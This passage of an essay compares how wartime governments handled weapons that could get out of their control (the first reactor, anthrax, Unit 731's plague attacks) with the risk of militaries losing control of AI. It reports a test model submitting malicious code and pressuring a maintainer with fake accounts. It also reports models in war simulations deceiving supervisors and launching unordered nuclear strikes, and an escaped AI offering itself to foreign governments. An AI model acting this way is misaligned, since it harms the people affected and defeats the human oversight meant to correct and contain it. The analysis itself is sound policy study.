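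Compton was less cautious in practice. In late 1942 he let Fermi build the first nuclear reactor under a football stand in Chicago, although he knew that a runaway reaction there would be a disaster. He didn't tell the president of the university because, he later explained, the president could only have refused (*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016)). The former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg found no sign that the scientists took the question about the atmosphere to civilian leaders either. The calculation then ruled out the danger before anyone had to decide whether to give up the bomb because of it. So the case shows how a few scientists handled such a danger, but not what a wartime cabinet would have done.

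Nobody can do a similar calculation for AI. The physicists understood nuclei and radiation well enough to reach a reassuring answer even with pessimistic assumptions, but no theory sets an upper limit on what a more capable model might do. Rendall and colleagues note that Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that is, by hypothesis, beyond our understanding. They reply that a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They are right, but a wartime government would still have no number to weigh against the harm of defeat, and could believe whichever expert supported its plans.

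### Germ weapons

Germs resemble a runaway AI more closely than a bomb does, because they can keep spreading after their owner wants them to stop.

In 1942 and 1943 British scientists exploded anthrax bombs near tethered sheep on Gruinard, an island off north-west Scotland. Anthrax spores can survive in soil for decades, and Britain did not declare the island safe until 1990. Britain also made about five million cattle cakes containing anthrax, to drop on German fields to kill livestock. No other country seems to have mass-produced a usable germ weapon against animals during the war, according to *Application of multi-criteria decision analysis techniques and decision support framework*. In 1944 Churchill ordered half a million anthrax bombs from the United States in case Germany used germs first, but the war ended before the factory had made any.

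Britain never used these weapons. It meant them for retaliation, as it did gas, and Germany never gave it cause to use them. Fear of harming its own side probably had little influence on this. Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, so an attack on Germany was unlikely to start an epidemic in Britain, though contaminated farmland might have caused problems for an advancing Allied army.

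Japan did use germs, mainly against China, which could not reply in kind. *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* (Tsuneishi, 2005) describes attacks organised by a military doctor, Ishii Shiro. The first, in 1939, put typhoid and other germs into a river that supplied Soviet troops. It probably made few of them ill, but a Japanese soldier who spilled some of the contaminated water died of typhoid. In October 1940 Japanese bombers dropped plague-infected fleas on the Chinese city of Ningbo, where 106 people died. A few months later Ishii admitted to his superior that starting an epidemic was harder than he had thought.

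In 1942 Ishii's unit spread cholera and other diseases on the battlefield in Zhejiang province, and Japanese troops then advanced into the infected area. A captured Japanese medic later told American interrogators that more than 10,000 of the troops had fallen ill and more than 1,700 had died. He had seen these figures at a headquarters in Nanjing, and thought the real death toll was higher because officials often understated losses. EBSCO's *Unit 731* says only that more than a thousand soldiers caught cholera, so the scale of the accident is uncertain. Japan's germ attacks in China killed far more Chinese people, with estimates ranging from 30,000 to more than 500,000.

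After Zhejiang the Japanese army staff lost confidence in germ weapons, but the army responded by looking for one that would be safer for its own men. By the end of 1944 Ishii's unit had developed a pottery bomb that needed very little explosive to break open, so that the plague fleas inside would survive and scatter among the enemy. In early 1945 the unit was breeding fleas to fill it.

Ishii also planned to attack San Diego and other Californian cities with plague-infected fleas, using aircraft launched from submarines. General Umezu Yoshijiro, the army chief of staff, rejected the plan in 1945. SOFREP's *The Terrifying Cherry Blossoms at Night of the Japanese Military* quotes him as warning that a war between Japan and America would become "an endless battle of humanity against bacteria". This is the closest either case comes to a wartime leader refusing a weapon because nobody could control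 it, but SOFREP gives a lack of submarines as his main reason. Cox (2021), in *I-400 and Operation Cherry Blossoms at Night*, adds that Umezu became interested again in August, when it seemed the navy might finish more submarines. Japan was close to defeat by then, and a losing side would be expected to accept more risk, as in the worked example, but the prospect of more submarines may explain his change of mind just as well.

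### What AI systems have already done

There is now some practical evidence of the danger from AI. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. In its assessment of the incident, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

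The institute replayed the scenario in a follow-up study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. So an army could not assume that a model that correctly answers questions about the rules of war will follow them during an operation.

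Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they were also more likely to say they were being tested. They may have become safer, or they may behave better when they think they are being tested.

Military simulations give similar grounds for concern. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which five models played the leaders of rival countries. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose extreme violence, including nuclear attack. In a later experiment with 12 models, some deceived their supervisors without being told to and disobeyed orders by launching nuclear strikes. More reasoning did not remove the problem. These models are now old, and none controlled a real weapon.

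On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release them. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop.

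None of this was an irreversible loss of control. In the British incident, people discovered what the model had done and ended the test. The companies still control the models that Axios describes and are deciding what to do with them. The British incident shows that a leading model can have the tendency to break rules and will act on it when people give it the opportunity, which are two of the three conditions for loss of control described earlier. It does not show that the model could have resisted a determined effort to shut it down. The Axios report suggests that models are closer to meeting the third condition, capability, but a model that is difficult to contain in a test has not necessarily escaped, and might not survive for long if it did.

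The reports also suggest how war could increase the danger. The institute had turned off the model's safeguards to test its abilities, and an army that wanted a hacking tool might turn them off permanently. Axios found that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that restricting a model to internal use does not make it safe, but a government at war could still use an unreleased model on military networks.

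### What American and Chinese officials say

American documents mostly treat control as a question of reliability. In 2020 the Defense Department adopted the principle that people must be able to switch off a deployed AI system that behaves in unintended ways. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that experts often cannot explain why a model produces a particular output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake. The plan proposed a research programme on controlling AI.

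The US government puts more emphasis on speed. The administration has also promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race, and in its AI strategy the military treats moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In September 2026, according to a New York Times headline they cite, Trump said a smart president was all it would take to rein in AI. A president who believes this has little reason to let fear of AI limit a war effort.

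Chinese civilian documents describe loss of control more directly. In September 2024 a national standards committee warned in its AI Safety Governance Framework that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. Xi has also called for human control of AI at his summits with Trump.

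These statements are weak evidence of what China would do in a war. The framework is guidance for civilian developers, and Ding's comparison supports going faster once the brakes work as much as it supports slowing down. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the reason could be a shortage of chips or an interest in more practical uses of AI, rather than fear of losing control.

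*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, reviews dozens of articles by Chinese officers and defence researchers. Many of these writers doubted that AI was trustworthy enough for combat, and some feared that it would cause unwanted escalation. They worried mostly about systems that fail or misjudge a situation in battle, not about permanently losing control of one. An army with that concern will try to build a more reliable system, much as the Japanese army tried to build a safer germ bomb.

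Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. Chinese and American officials have taken the danger more seriously than that in official statements, but neither government is known to have given up a useful military AI system because people might permanently lose control of it. Their commitments, such as keeping people in charge of nuclear launch, require them to give up little.

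Governments have sometimes accepted a military disadvantage to keep control of their own weapons. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe, although the locks could delay the weapons' use in a war. But Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later said that the air force had set the codes for its long-range missiles to eight zeros so that the locks would not delay a launch. The air force has disputed this. Kennedy's decision shows that a president can put control ahead of readiness in peacetime. If Blair was right, officers who care more about readiness can undo such a decision without telling anyone.

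### What an accident would do

An accident might convince leaders where warnings had failed. Past accidents with dangerous weapons, however, led first to secrecy or excuses.

| Accident | First official response | What changed later |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese troops catch cholera, Zhejiang, 1942 | Officials reportedly trimmed the figures | The army sought a safer germ bomb |
| Anthrax reaches the mainland near Gruinard, 1943 | Britain compensated farmers and reportedly blamed a passing ship | Britain kept its anthrax programme |
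| Allied mustard gas escapes at Bari, 1943 | The Allies censored the news | The Allies kept their gas stocks and did not use them |
| An American hydrogen bomb test spreads fallout, 1954 | Officials called the test routine | A treaty banned tests in the air nine years later |

The 1954 test is the most encouraging example. The bomb exploded with about two and a half times the force its designers had expected and exposed several hundred people to radioactive fallout, including the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* describes how the accident ended the secrecy around American hydrogen bombs. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission then suggested that the boat must have been inside the danger zone. Protests spread worldwide, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the air. But the accident happened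 in peacetime, when newspapers could report it and governments could negotiate for years, and even then the United States finished that year's series of tests.

In a war, the response to an AI accident would depend heavily on where it happened. If a model escaped inside its builder's military networks, the builder would probably conceal the escape, because an enemy that knew which systems were failing could attack at once.

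Concealment would also keep the accident from producing mutual restraint, because only the government that suffered it would be frightened. In the worked example, an enemy that still put the risk at 5% would race, and a government that now put it at 30% would race in response. If both learned of the accident and believed it, they might both hold back. The frightened government would therefore have some reason to tell its enemy, but doing so would reveal a weakness, and the enemy might think the story was a trick.

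An accident that first damaged the enemy's networks would look like an attack, and the enemy would be more likely to retaliate than to believe an apology. An escaped system might also make itself useful to the other side. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a superintelligence could send its own code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. A country losing a war might accept the offer instead of helping to contain the system.

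Restraint would be most likely after an accident that hurt both sides and spread to neutral countries, whose experts could publish evidence that neither government controlled. The accident would have to be serious enough to frighten leaders but still reversible, and people would have to understand it quickly. Even then, each government might conclude that only the other's engineers had been careless, or that its own next model would be safer. The Japanese army, for example, had its new bomb within about two years of the cholera in Zhejiang.
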